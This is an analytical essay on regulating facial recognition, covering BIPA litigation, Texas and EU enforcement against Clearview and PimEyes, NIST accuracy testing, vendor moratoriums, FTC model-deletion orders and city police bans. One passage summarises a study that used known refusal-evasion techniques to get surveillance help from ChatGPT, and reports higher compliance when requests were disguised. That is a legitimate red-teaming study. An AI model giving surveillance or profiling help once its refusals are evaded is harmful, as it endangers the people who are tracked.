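BIPA relies on consent, which can mean very little at work. The act accepts a release that an employee signs "as a condition of employment", so the bakery can turn away anyone who refuses. Consent to an app is hardly better, because in most other states with such laws a user can agree by ticking a box. Michael Karanicolas, a legal scholar at Dalhousie University in Canada, doubts that anybody reads the terms. In WBHM's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void*, he calls informed consent "clearly ineffective" as a basis for these laws.

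The consent rule is mostly paperwork for a company that already deals with the people it scans, but it restricts a company that has no dealings with them much more. Facebook's old tagging feature computed a template for each face in an uploaded photograph, including those of people who had never used Facebook. Nobody can collect a signed release from a stranger in the background of a picture, so the consent rule comes close to banning software like this.

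The lawsuit over that feature produced the $650 million settlement. In November 2021, nine months after a judge approved it, Facebook shut the feature down worldwide and said it would delete the templates of more than a billion people. The company blamed public concern and unclear regulation, and it was also facing other pressure over privacy, so BIPA, though only an Illinois law, was probably one of several causes of the worldwide shutdown. But Facebook kept the photographs and the recognition software, so it could compute the templates again. No regulator ordered it to delete the software, though the US Federal Trade Commission has ordered some other companies to delete theirs. By 2024 Facebook was testing facial recognition against scam advertisements that used celebrities' faces, and the NameTag code appeared in its glasses app two years later.

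Meta, Facebook's parent company, also seems to have withdrawn a product from particular states. People suing it over the face filters in its Messenger app say Meta disabled the filters in Illinois and Texas in 2022 (Swift, 2026, *Meta loss in US biometric privacy case in Ill. underscores facial-filter risks*). Meta argued that California law should govern the case, which would have ended it because California lets individuals sue only over data breaches. In February 2026, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel ruled that Illinois law applies, which closes off an easy way for companies to escape BIPA through their terms of service.

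Clearview AI, a New York company, copied billions of face pictures from websites and social media without asking anyone, and it sells police the ability to search them. The American Civil Liberties Union sued it under BIPA's consent rule. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its gallery to most private customers nationwide, and to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years. BIPA exempts police, but the settlement still cut Illinois police off from Clearview because the law applied to their supplier. The five-year ban ends in 2027, and Clearview could then argue that BIPA's contractor exemption covers its sales to Illinois police.

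A separate class action ended in March 2025 with a settlement worth about $51 million. Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so the people whose facial data it had taken received a claim on 23% of the company's value. That claim will be worth more if Clearview's business of selling face searches grows.

Neither settlement affected federal agencies. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, reported that the Bureau of Indian Affairs was using the service before it announced plans to buy six accounts for missing-person investigations. House Democrats have also questioned 12 Department of Homeland Security technology contractors, including Clearview, about personal data and safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *Palantir, Clearview AI, and 10 Other DHS Tech Firms Face Questions* (2026).

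### One enforcer in Texas

Texas passed a similar law in 2009 but let only its attorney general enforce it, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. For 13 years no attorney general sued anyone under it. Then Texas sued Meta over the same tagging feature, and in 2024 Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion, more than twice what it had paid in Illinois. Google agreed to pay almost as much in 2025, although that settlement also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing.

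Leaving enforcement to one official has advantages. An attorney general is unlikely to sue a small business over a missing form, and can threaten a large company without thousands of claimants. But the state keeps any money recovered, and residents have no remedy if the official chooses not to act. Illinois's act was also almost unused for its first seven years, until a few private lawyers began suing under it.

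Most states that have acted since have followed Texas. WBHM reports that 23 states have passed or expanded laws against the mass collection of biometric data, and that attorneys general enforce most of these laws. California and Washington let residents sue in some cases. Karanicolas acknowledges that class actions often pay the lawyers well and the class members very little, but he thinks they change how companies behave. Privacy advocates say the industry has lobbied hard against private lawsuits, which suggests that companies also think they matter.

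The newer state laws add duties. Colorado's rules on deleting biometric data go further than BIPA's in some respects, and a law Louisiana passed in May 2026 requires companies to get consent before processing biometrics, according to Venable's *Biometric Data in Focus* (2026). If Texas is a guide, the effect of these duties will depend on who holds office.

### Europe's wider rule and its unpaid fines

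The EU protects biometric data more broadly than Illinois does. The GDPR treats data that uniquely identifies someone by physical or behavioural characteristics as a special category, alongside health records and religious beliefs. This includes the way a person walks, which BIPA does not mention. An ordinary photograph counts only once someone processes it to identify the person in it. Companies may use such data only under an exception, such as explicit consent. European regulators doubt that workers can freely consent to an employer's request, so a release signed as a condition of employment would generally not be valid consent. A parallel directive allows police to process biometric data only when strictly necessary.

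This broad protection has been hard to enforce against Clearview. In 2022 the Italian, Greek and French regulators each fined the company €20 million and ordered it to delete the data of people in their countries. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied, and the Netherlands imposed a fine of €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total more than €95 million, and Clearview is not known to have paid any of them. The company has no office in the EU, denies that EU law applies to it, and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. The Dutch regulator responded that it was looking into whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable.

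Britain's ICO fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine the next year because Clearview served only foreign law enforcement, but a higher tribunal sided with the ICO in 2025. The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. According to Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, the campaign group Privacy International argues that working for foreign police does not exempt a company from British data protection law. Another issue is whether Clearview monitors people's behaviour, because British law can apply to a foreign company that monitors people in the UK. Clearview says it only matches pictures.

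Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of face images from the internet or CCTV footage. The ban applies regardless of consent, and regulators do not have to weigh a company's interests against those of the people pictured. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The same article also limits live identification by police.

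The AI Act's ban on untargeted scraping of facial images does not cover a company that searches the web for pictures of one particular person. The words "create or expand" also suggest that a company could stop scraping and keep the gallery it has, although the GDPR would still apply to that gallery. A regulator that cannot collect a GDPR fine from a company in New York will find an AI Act fine no easier to collect. The ban is more useful against European customers, whom regulators can reach, and against any European company that might copy Clearview.

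### Companies that nobody can serve

PimEyes, which is harder to locate than Clearview, runs a public search engine that uses a picture of a face to find other pictures of the same person online. Critics say stalkers can use it, while the company promotes it as a way to find deepfakes and stolen pictures. PimEyes withdrew from Illinois because of BIPA, and its site is not easily accessible there.

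Brandon Wise, a lawyer, found pictures of Illinois residents still in the company's gallery of nearly three billion images, and he sued on behalf of five residents. His firm tried to deliver the papers to the chief executive in Tbilisi, Georgia, and then at an address in Dubai. It also sent someone to the company's apparent headquarters in Belize, but that person found no official there. "It felt like we were suing a ghost," Wise told WBHM. The case ended after nearly two years without a hearing.

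The withdrawal protected people in Illinois from searches by their neighbours, but anyone in Indiana could still search for them. BIPA is most effective against companies with offices, bank accounts and reputations in the United States. Those companies are also the most likely to have safeguards. If they give up facial recognition while PimEyes carries on, the remaining services will be worse on average than those that left.

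A company can sometimes avoid BIPA by not holding the data. In *Barnett v. Apple*, an Illinois court ruled that Apple did not possess the face and fingerprint data that unlocks its devices, because the data stayed on the devices and outside Apple's control, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *2023 Case Report* (2023). Samsung won a similar case in August 2026. This may be one of the act's better effects, even though it looks like a loophole, since it rewards companies that keep templates out of a central gallery.

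The legal position changes when the data leaves the phone. Apple's Photos app groups pictures by person, using a template of 128 numbers for each face, and can copy the templates to Apple's servers in encrypted form. Apple argued that it could not be responsible for data it cannot read. On 30 September 2026 Judge Rosenstengel rejected that argument, holding that encryption does not prevent Apple from controlling data on its own servers (Rijo, 2026, *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*). Apple does not dispute that it never asked users for written consent. A trial must still decide whether the 128 numbers are a scan of face geometry and whether they can identify anybody.

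### Whether faces are scarce

A limit on data works best when the data is hard to get. Fingerprints are hard to get because a company normally needs a person to touch its scanner, so a rule that applies at that point covers nearly all fingerprint collection. This may be why Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) suits time clocks so well, even though they were not the greatest threat to privacy.

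Faces differ from other biometric data because people show them in public and publish pictures of them. Clearview collected billions of pictures of faces without physical contact with anyone, and PimEyes built its gallery with so little visible organisation that a lawyer could not find its office. Police forces already have photographs of people they have arrested. Even requiring a company to delete its pictures along with its templates achieves little if another company can scrape the same pictures again.

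Very large galleries that link faces to names, or to web pages that reveal them, remain scarce. Building one takes time, and the owner has to keep it up to date. Clearview's defence supports this. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company told the Court of Appeal an order to delete data could end its business. Clearview had a reason to exaggerate, because it wanted the court to find the order disproportionate. But the claim is credible, because police can get matching software from several vendors and pay Clearview largely for its pictures.

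It therefore makes sense for regulators to target the gallery, but they have mostly pursued the company that owns it, which may be abroad or impossible to find. Its customers are easier to reach. In 2021 Sweden's privacy regulator fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, for using Clearview without authorisation. It also ordered the police to train their staff and, where confidentiality rules allowed, to tell the people whose data they had given to the company. BIPA, by contrast, exempts public bodies like the police.

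## Rules on the recognition model

Facial recognition needs software to compare a face with those in a gallery, so a government could restrict the software and leave the pictures alone. A rule at the model layer limits which models a company may build, sell or keep. It might require a company to have a model independently tested before selling it, or to delete a model trained on pictures the company had no right to use.

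A rule on a face recognition model differs from a rule on the product that contains it. The model is a file of numbers used to turn a picture of a face into a template. The product usually adds a program that finds faces in a picture, a search tool, a threshold setting and storage for a gallery. A product may contain several models, and the same model may be used in many products. When Meta removed the NameTag code from its glasses app, it changed a product but was not required to delete the model.

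### Tampa in 2001

On 29 June 2001 police in Tampa, Florida, began scanning faces on Seventh Avenue in Ybor City, a busy nightlife district. They used several dozen cameras, monitored by staff, and a program called Face-IT that compared faces with a database of suspects' photographs. Stanley and Steinhardt (2002), in *Drawing a Blank*, examined the operators' logs, which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had obtained under Florida's open-records law. The logs recorded 14 possible matches over four days in July, all of them wrong. Two paired a passer-by with a suspect of the opposite sex. The software never recognised anybody in the database, and the police stopped using it on 11 August.

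Tampa formally gave up the system two years later. The manufacturer had paid for it, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Tampa Police Nix Facial Recognition* (2003), so cost is unlikely to have been the reason. The ACLU reported that the police said "it's just proven not to have any benefit to us". A trial at Boston's Logan airport produced so many false alerts that the contractor who assessed it wanted at least two people at each workstation.

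Tampa's system was weak at capturing faces as well as at recognizing them. Operators had to zoom in on each face by hand, and on one Friday they captured 457 faces in a district that drew about 125,000 visitors. Even a perfect recognition model would have missed almost every wanted person, because the cameras captured the faces of fewer than four visitors in a thousand. But trained models can now also pick faces out of video, so much of what Tampa lacked was software.

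Later tests by NIST, the US standards institute, support this conclusion. The best algorithms failed in about 5% of searches in 2010, about 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. NIST runs these tests on stored photographs, so better cameras cannot explain much of the gain. It credited a type of neural network that developers had adopted in the meantime.

Stanley writes that Tampa's failure helped discredit the technology, and that apart from three small jurisdictions, no American city tried live recognition on its streets again until New Orleans. Weak software explains only the early part of that gap. Chicago and Detroit later bought similar systems but never turned them on, which Stanley attributes to public opposition.

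### Vendors that refuse to sell

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large technology companies stopped selling face recognition to the police. IBM told Congress that it would leave the business for the foreseeable future, and Amazon announced a one-year pause that it hoped would give Congress time to write rules (Fortune, 2020). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, then promised not to sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*).

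Congress has not passed such a law. The latest attempt is a bill that would require federal agencies to get explicit authorisation from Congress for biometric systems (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*).

Microsoft has kept its promise in its contracts. Anyone setting up its face service must agree not to use it for an American police department, and Microsoft says it will keep this rule until strong regulation exists. Other customers must now apply for access and state what they want the service for. The promise does not cover police in other countries. Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services refers to state and local police, which would leave out federal agencies.

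Amazon extended its pause "until further notice" in May 2021 (Reuters, *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*, 2021). Its cloud division, AWS, still lists the moratorium in terms it updated in May 2026, but the moratorium covers only police departments' use of Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations. Searches for missing persons are exempt. Rekognition can also follow a person through a video when the face is not visible, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*, and the moratorium does not mention that feature.

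After the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition, Amazon told Computer Weekly that the disclosure did not indicate a breach of its moratorium, because Rekognition has many functions unrelated to faces. A former employee has alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold the face service to UK police despite the moratorium. Amazon denies breaking its promise, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

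The moratorium does not cover armies. In November 2026 the Guardian reported, citing leaked documents and military sources, that Israel's military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's servers to use Rekognition. Amazon's spokesperson replied that the company had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. If so, Amazon would also struggle to notice if a police department broke the moratorium.

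IBM's refusal has turned out to be the loosest. In 2023 it signed a £54.7 million contract with the British government for a system that lets police and immigration officers search fingerprints and face photographs. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 promise, because it had given up general-purpose face recognition and the British system could not take in video.

These refusals have lasted more than six years, twice as long as California's moratorium on face recognition with body cameras. They have probably lasted partly because police mostly bought face recognition from specialist firms, which kept selling it. The three companies therefore gave up only a small market, and most police forces lost nothing. According to the AI Now Institute, Microsoft and Amazon called publicly for regulation while large vendors lobbied against bans and moratoriums. Smith celebrated a 2020 Washington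 State law that many organisations considered weak and that undercut a possible ban on government use.

### Testing accuracy

NIST has the most influential test of face recognition. Developers send in their software, and NIST runs it on photographs that the developers have never seen, so they cannot tune a model to the test. For searches of a gallery it reports the false alert rate and the miss rate, where

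miss rate = searches that fail to return a person who is in the gallery ÷ all searches for people who are in it.

Changing the threshold lowers either the miss rate or the false alert rate and raises the other, so neither means much alone. In 2025 NEC, a Japanese vendor, reported a miss rate of 0.07% in a NIST test with a gallery of 12 million people. That test mostly used good portrait photographs taken from the front. In the British test of Corsight's software on a moving crowd, the miss rate was 11% at a threshold that produced very few false alerts.

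The choice of model greatly affects fairness. In 2019 NIST compared 189 algorithms and found that many made 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Some of the most accurate algorithms had much smaller gaps. Police officers cannot correct these gaps by using cameras carefully, and buyers would not know about them without a test.

NIST cannot keep a bad model off the market, because its tests are voluntary and have no pass mark, so legislators have to set the consequences of a poor result. Washington's law requires vendors to open their software to independent tests of accuracy and bias. Virginia's 2022 law allows local police to use only software that has had a true positive rate of at least 98% in a relevant NIST test, with little variation between demographic groups. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency,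 can also act against false claims. In December 2024 it settled with IntelliVision, which it had accused of claiming without evidence that its software was free of racial and gender bias.

Virginia's 98% true positive standard is easy to meet when the best algorithms miss less than 0.1% of matches. It also counts missed matches rather than the false matches that lead to wrongful arrests. NIST fixes the false match rate when it measures true positives, but police can use a different threshold from the one NIST tested.

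A 2018 experiment by the ACLU shows how much the confidence threshold matters. The ACLU used Amazon's Rekognition to compare the members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and the software wrongly matched 28 of them. Amazon objected that the ACLU had left the threshold at the default of 80%, although Amazon recommended at least 95% for identifying people. The test made more than 13 million comparisons, so about one in 480,000 produced a wrong match, and a higher threshold would have removed many of these errors. But a police department could also have left the default in place.

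### Orders to delete a model

The FTC has a stronger tool for models that a company built improperly. Everalbum, a Californian company, ran a photo storage app called Ever, which began grouping users' photos by the faces in them in 2017. The FTC alleged that Everalbum told users it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, even though it was on by default for most users and they could not turn it off. The company also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. It used faces from some users' photos to train face recognition software that it sold to businesses.

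The settlement, announced in January 2021, required Everalbum to delete the photographs, the templates and any models it had developed with them. Federal law forbids deceptive business practices, and the FTC reasoned that a company that obtains data by deception should not keep what it gained from the data, including a trained model. Training adjusts the numbers in the model slightly for each batch of pictures, and deleting the pictures afterwards does not reverse those adjustments. There is usually no reliable way to remove the effect of one group of pictures without retraining the model, so the company has to delete the whole model.

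This reasoning makes the penalty roughly equal to the cost of retraining, which may be small. Everalbum had closed the Ever app in 2020 and continued as Paravision, a face recognition vendor. Paravision said it had launched a new model, trained without Ever users' data, four months before the settlement. So the order probably cost the company little, though it confirmed a principle.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of its shops from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The system produced thousands of false matches, and in one case staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. It once generated more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops in five days for a single picture in the database. The FTC's December 2023 order required Rite Aid to delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

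But Rite Aid had bought its software from vendors who were not parties to the case, so they could go on selling any model they had trained on other pictures. The part of the order that affected shoppers most was probably a five-year ban on Rite Aid using face recognition for surveillance, which is a rule on deployment.

A deletion order punishes a particular company for how it got its data, but any company with lawfully obtained pictures can still build an equally capable model.

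### Free models and chatbots

Anyone can download a face recognition model for free. In 2017 the programmer Davis King released one with dlib, his free software library. It scored 99.38% on a standard test of 6,000 pairs of photographs, or about 37 mistakes. A later model, ArcFace from the open InsightFace project, scored 99.83%, or about ten mistakes. The test uses news photographs of well-known people, so both scores overstate how accurate the models are in harder conditions such as a crowded street, where a commercial product would do better.

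Withdrawing a free model, or the data behind it, does little to stop people using it. Microsoft published about ten million web pictures of some 100,000 people for training face recognition. It took the collection down in 2019, but copies kept circulating, and ArcFace had already used a cleaned-up version for training. InsightFace licenses its trained models for non-commercial research only, but it cannot check what someone does with a copy on a private computer.

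A police force using a free model would still need engineers, servers and a gallery, and would have no vendor to hold responsible for mistakes, so most forces will probably keep buying finished products. Free models matter more to small vendors, foreign governments under sanctions and individuals, and Amazon's refusal to sell would not stop any of them.

General-purpose AI models raise a different problem, because nobody sells them as surveillance tools. Some can recognise faces, and only their developers' training stops them from doing so. In 2023 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 that could interpret pictures, and said it refused more than 98% of requests to identify people. A model can also help identify people without recognising their faces itself. In 2024 two Harvard students identified strangers by linking Meta's glasses to PimEyes, the public face search engine, and using a language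 model to find names in the results. Training the language model to refuse to identify faces would not have stopped them, because PimEyes did the face matching.

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, would help plan or build surveillance. Between March and May 2026, Hussain sent 110 requests through ChatGPT's public website without logging in. The requests covered seven kinds of task, including designing camera networks and profiling individuals. Half were plain requests, and half used known techniques for getting round a model's refusals. A person then read every answer.

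ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests (60%) and 40 of the 55 disguised ones (73%), or 66% overall. The researchers warn that these rates describe only the requests they tested, since people could make endless different surveillance requests. The disguised requests used techniques that had already worked on ChatGPT in a pilot. The researchers counted one answer to each request, and OpenAI does not disclose which model version answered. Some requests were ordinary technical questions that a shopping centre's security contractor might ask. The results are still good evidence that ChatGPT refuses such requests inconsistently, but they are weaker evidence of danger, because the researchers did not test whether the answers would work or whether they told people more than a web search would.

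The developer of a hosted model can at least act on the uses it sees. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts, apparently linked to China, that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media for protests. OpenAI would not have known about this use if the account holders had been running a downloaded model.

### Few makers, one correction

Supporters of model rules argue that few companies can build a capable model, so a regulator has few to oversee. They add that one correction reaches every user, whereas cameras have to be inspected one at a time. NIST's findings on race are the best example for this argument. If a vendor fixes a model that confuses Black women with one another, every police force that installs the update benefits, including those that never noticed the fault.

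The claim that only a few developers make the models is out of date for face recognition. NIST's 2018 test covered 39 developers, at least 28 of which beat the most accurate algorithm from late 2013, and its 2019 study covered 99. A government could license the vendors that sell to its own police, but it could not control the technology through a few firms. The claim is closer to true for the most capable general-purpose models, which come from a handful of companies, and proposals to limit the training of such models depend on it.

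Where a model runs determines whether a correction reaches every user. When Microsoft introduced its approval process for face recognition, it gave existing customers a year to get approval or lose access. It could enforce this because the models ran on its own servers. A police force that runs the software itself decides when to update, and it has a reason to wait because a new algorithm requires recomputing every template. ArcFace's developers cannot update the copies on other people's computers.

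Hosting also gives a vendor less control than it might seem. OpenAI found the accounts it banned by looking at how people used its service, while Amazon says it cannot see what its customers run. To make vendors police their customers, a legislature would have to require some monitoring, and hospitals and banks that use the same cloud services would have good reason to object.

### What a more accurate model does

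Many police leaders and vendors say that accuracy standards would answer the main objection to face recognition, since the known wrongful arrests came from bad matches. That is largely true for people the software confuses with a suspect. A standard strict enough to exclude the worst products would have prevented many of the searches of Rite Aid's customers.

The standard does not protect people whom the software recognises correctly, and a better model makes it easier to track them. Suppose a city's cameras capture a million faces a day, and the police want to trace a man who passed 20 of them. The figures for both models are invented, though the better model's false match rate is close to the one in the British test of Corsight.

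| | Weak model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recognising him at each camera | 50% | 90% |
| False matches | 1 in 10,000 comparisons | 1 in 100 million comparisons |
| Correct sightings in a day | 10 | 18 |
| False sightings in a day | 100 | 0.01 |

With the weak model, the police get 110 sightings and cannot tell which ten are right. With the better model, they get a nearly complete record of his day and a false sighting about once every 100 days.

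The difference grows if the city tries to track everybody. With a gallery of a million residents, the weak model would attach about 100 wrong names to every face, making its results worthless, while the better model would attach a wrong name to about one face in a hundred. Poor accuracy helped keep Tampa's cameras from following anyone, and an accuracy standard would remove that obstacle.

Opponents of the technology have therefore stopped basing their case on its mistakes. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) gives the Electronic Frontier Foundation's position that face recognition is too dangerous for police to use, whether or not it is fully accurate. Supporters can reply that murder investigators need a reliable record of one person's movements, and that courts can decide when police may have it.

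Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute has warned that a weak rule can "normalize or legitimize" a system that the public might otherwise reject. An accuracy standard carries that risk, because a police force can present a good NIST score as if it were approval to scan a street. NIST tests whether software finds the right face in a set of photographs, not whether the police should use it.

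## Rules on who may use facial recognition, and for what

A government can restrict who may run a facial recognition search, and for what purpose, without restricting the cameras, galleries or software. Such a rule applies at the deployment layer, where somebody acts on a match. Everything needed for a forbidden search stays in place, so the rule works only if somebody detects violations.

### Collection or use

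The best-known official argument for regulating use is PCAST's *Big Data and Privacy* (2014), a report to President Obama from his council of science advisers. The council doubted that limits on collecting data would work, and its reasons apply well to cameras. Most sensors, like San Diego's streetlights, record more than their owners need, and nobody can know at the time what later software will find. A shop's video from 2005 did not include customers' names, but a modern model could match many of the faces against a gallery. Asking for consent doesn't help, because "only in some fantasy world do users actually read these notices". The council also doubted that companies could reliably delete data they had copied to many places, or keep data anonymous once others could combine it with new sources.

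In the council's account, a collector records the data, an analyser draws conclusions from it, and a user makes a decision about somebody. The harm comes from the user's decision, so the council wanted the law to focus on that decision. Software could attach permissions to each record and log every access, and penalties would deter people from ignoring the permissions.

The council's members included Eric Schmidt of Google and Craig Mundie of Microsoft, whose companies stood to gain from light rules on collection. But researchers without that interest agreed with some of the council's premises. Landau (2015) argued that notice makes little sense when organisations gather many small pieces of information, and that people face too many complex decisions for consent to be realistic.

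*Why Collection Matters* (Brookman and Hans, 2013), written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, lists five dangers of collecting data: breaches, misuse by employees, new uses that people did not want, government access, and the caution people feel when they think someone is watching. A company can fully control only the new uses, and even that control may end if the company changes its mind or goes bankrupt and sells its assets. It cannot guarantee that hackers will stay out or that a court will never order it to hand over the data.

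*Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use* (Schneier, 2016) summarises a lecture in which the philosopher made a deeper objection, based on Philip Pettit's idea of domination as one person's ability to interfere in another's affairs. On this view, a police force that holds a record of everybody's movements has power over them even if it never looks at the record. *Deregulating Collection* (Nissenbaum, 2017) calls the opposing position, that the law should regulate how data is used rather than whether it is collected, "big data exceptionalism".

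The legal scholar William Simon, in Boston Review, is skeptical of a common argument for limiting police surveillance, that officials will stretch any permission they get. He points out that people could make the same argument against almost any kind of law enforcement, and societies still have police.

The council's doubts about deletion apply more to commercial data than to police data. An advertising company may not know where all its copies are, but a police plate reader writes to one system, and New Hampshire can order police to clear it every three minutes. The council's preference for rules on use also assumes that someone keeps honest logs. American cities tested that assumption when they banned their own police from using facial recognition.

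### San Francisco's staff phones

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban all its departments, including the police, from using facial recognition (Mehrotra, 2019, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*). The ban took effect that July. Police had begun a 90-day test of software for searching mugshots in January, just as politicians were proposing the ban. They switched off access when the test ended but took down the servers only in July (Engadget, *San Francisco loosens facial recognition ban to allow newer iPhones*).

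The ban was aimed at police searches, but its definition of facial recognition covered verification as well as identification. As a result, the city could not lawfully issue current iPhones, which unlock by face, to its staff.

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors amended the ordinance in December 2019. *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019) lets a department possess a device with built-in face recognition if the manufacturer installed the feature, nobody can delete it, the department needs the device for other work and nobody uses the feature. So staff have to unlock their iPhones with passcodes. Before buying such a device, officials must state in writing that they are not buying it for face recognition. The department must certify its compliance each year and post the certificate online.

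Drafters could have avoided the problem by banning identification and allowing verification. But they would then have had to define the boundary between the two, and a department could have described a search of a small gallery as verification.

The same amendment made the ban harder to enforce. Anyone who wants to sue must first notify the city, and cannot sue if the city corrects the violation within 30 days. This works for a forbidden device, which the city can return, but works badly for a forbidden search, because detectives will still know the name after the department deletes the match.

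San Francisco's voters later loosened other parts of the same chapter but left the ban on face recognition in place. Under Proposition E, which passed in March 2024, police may use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy to the supervisors.

### Buying, using and asking

A city that bans its police from buying facial recognition software may still let them ask a neighbouring force to run a search. Cities have handled this differently.

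Pittsburgh's 2020 ordinance requires the council's approval before the city acquires or uses facial recognition. The public safety director can bypass the council for up to 90 days in an emergency. But the ordinance exempts databases and programs that another government body runs, such as Pennsylvania's JNET system. JNET holds driver's licence and prison photographs, and any police force in the state can search it. PublicSource reported that Pittsburgh's police had used JNET to identify a suspect from a Black Lives Matter protest in June 2020, while their policy stated that they did not use facial recognition. Councilman Ricky Burgess called the ordinance "a Pinocchio bill", though he voted for it.

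Minneapolis police had a similar arrangement, and had used the Hennepin County sheriff's facial recognition system 237 times in five years, according to Biometric Update's *Minneapolis passes restrictions on facial recognition use by local police*. The City of Minneapolis' *Ordinance No. 2021-006* (2021) forbids the city to acquire the technology, contract for access to it, or knowingly request or use information from it. Staff who receive a match by accident must stop using it when they find out, and delete it if the law allows. Medaria Arradondo, then the police chief, objected that nobody had consulted him. The ordinance became law without the mayor's signature.

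The wording differs most on searches by other bodies.

| City | Its own software | Asking another agency to search | A match that nobody requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Needs council approval, except in emergencies | Allowed on another government's system | Allowed from another government's system |
| San Francisco | Banned | Apparently banned | Allowed if the department logs it |
| Berkeley | Banned | Banned | Allowed as evidence about a specific crime |
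| Minneapolis | Banned | Banned | Staff must stop using it |

San Francisco's entry is uncertain because its amended ban covers information from face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device", and a regional agency's system is neither. But the ordinance excuses a department that accidentally receives a match only if the department did not ask for it, which would make little sense if asking were lawful.

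The Markup found that officials in six of the 17 cities it examined in 2021 acknowledged gaps like Pittsburgh's. Police in Madison, Wisconsin, said they could use matches from businesses, while those in Easthampton, Massachusetts, said they could accept matches from other agencies but not from businesses. The police chief in nearby Northampton thought both were lawful, but an ACLU lawyer said the city's ban had no such exceptions and forbade spending even staff time on facial recognition.

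Two further clauses in Minneapolis's ordinance got little attention at the time. Its definition of face recognition includes "capturing information about an individual" from a face, so it should cover software that estimates age or mood without identifying anyone. The ordinance also forbids contracts that give a company information to help it improve its face recognition. A city with that clause could not give a company its own photographs in exchange for searches, as Milwaukee's police later considered doing.

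The penalties are mild. An employee who breaks the rule on purpose faces discipline, the city must report violations each year, and a resident can ask a court to order compliance after giving the city 30 days to correct the problem. The city owes no damages. It bars evidence from forbidden searches only in its own proceedings, so the ban doesn't apply in the state courts that try the crimes for which police would want a match.

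### Searches by the force next door

In September 2020, a little over a year after San Francisco's ban began, a facial recognition match appeared in a criminal case there. Police had circulated a picture of a man suspected of firing a gun and asked other agencies to help identify him. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a partnership of federal, state and local agencies, ran the picture through its facial recognition software and sent back a name. Its director told The Markup that the centre does this with every identification request and that the city's ban does not bind it. San Francisco's police said officers had already recognised the man and that the department could not use such matches in future.

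After the ban began, the department made at least five more requests for searches, some to the regional centre and others to police in neighbouring Daly City, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*, which summarises a 2024 Washington Post investigation. None of the searches identified anyone. Techdirt, quoting the same investigation, notes that the figure came from a summary the department gave the supervisors.

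Austin's ban on facial recognition covers information from the software as well as the software itself, with some exceptions. Austin's police nevertheless made 13 requests for searches to a neighbouring department, and some led to arrests. An officer in the suburb of Leander ran several of the searches with a Clearview account and emailed most of the results back. Clearview forbids police to share accounts, but that rule did not stop an officer from running searches on another department's behalf and passing on the results. Austin's city council said it had been unaware of the practice.

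Minneapolis police searched the county's facial recognition system about 47 times a year before their ban. At that rate, San Francisco's police, who serve a larger city, would have run nearly 200 searches in the first four years of their own ban. If the five recorded searches are close to the true total, the ban stopped the great majority. But that figure leaves out any search that nobody recorded. Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, said that police were "using it but not saying they are using it", and if an officer emails a friendly officer in the next town to ask for a search, the city's own logs don't show it.

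A statewide rule leaves police with fewer neighbouring forces they can ask to run face recognition searches for them. When California's moratorium on face recognition with officers' cameras began in January 2020, the San Diego Police Department's *Use of Facial Recognition Devices* (2019) withdrew the application from officers' phones. The order applied to the whole department, and the state law also bound every neighbouring force. According to *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026), a federal bill reintroduced in September 2026 would go further by withholding some federal grants from states that don't pass matching bans.

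### Why the bans stopped spreading

About 18 American cities had banned police use of facial recognition by the end of 2020 and five more followed in 2021, but none did in 2022 or 2023, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. In 2024 the Security Industry Association, a trade group, counted bans in 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont. These counts are close, which suggests that most cities kept their bans even after others stopped adopting them.

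Politics seems to explain the timing better than technology does. The killing of George Floyd in May 2020 made police powers a central issue in many cities, and in 2021 worry about violent crime became widespread. Accuracy cannot explain why cities acted so quickly in 2020 and then stopped, because the software improved throughout the period.

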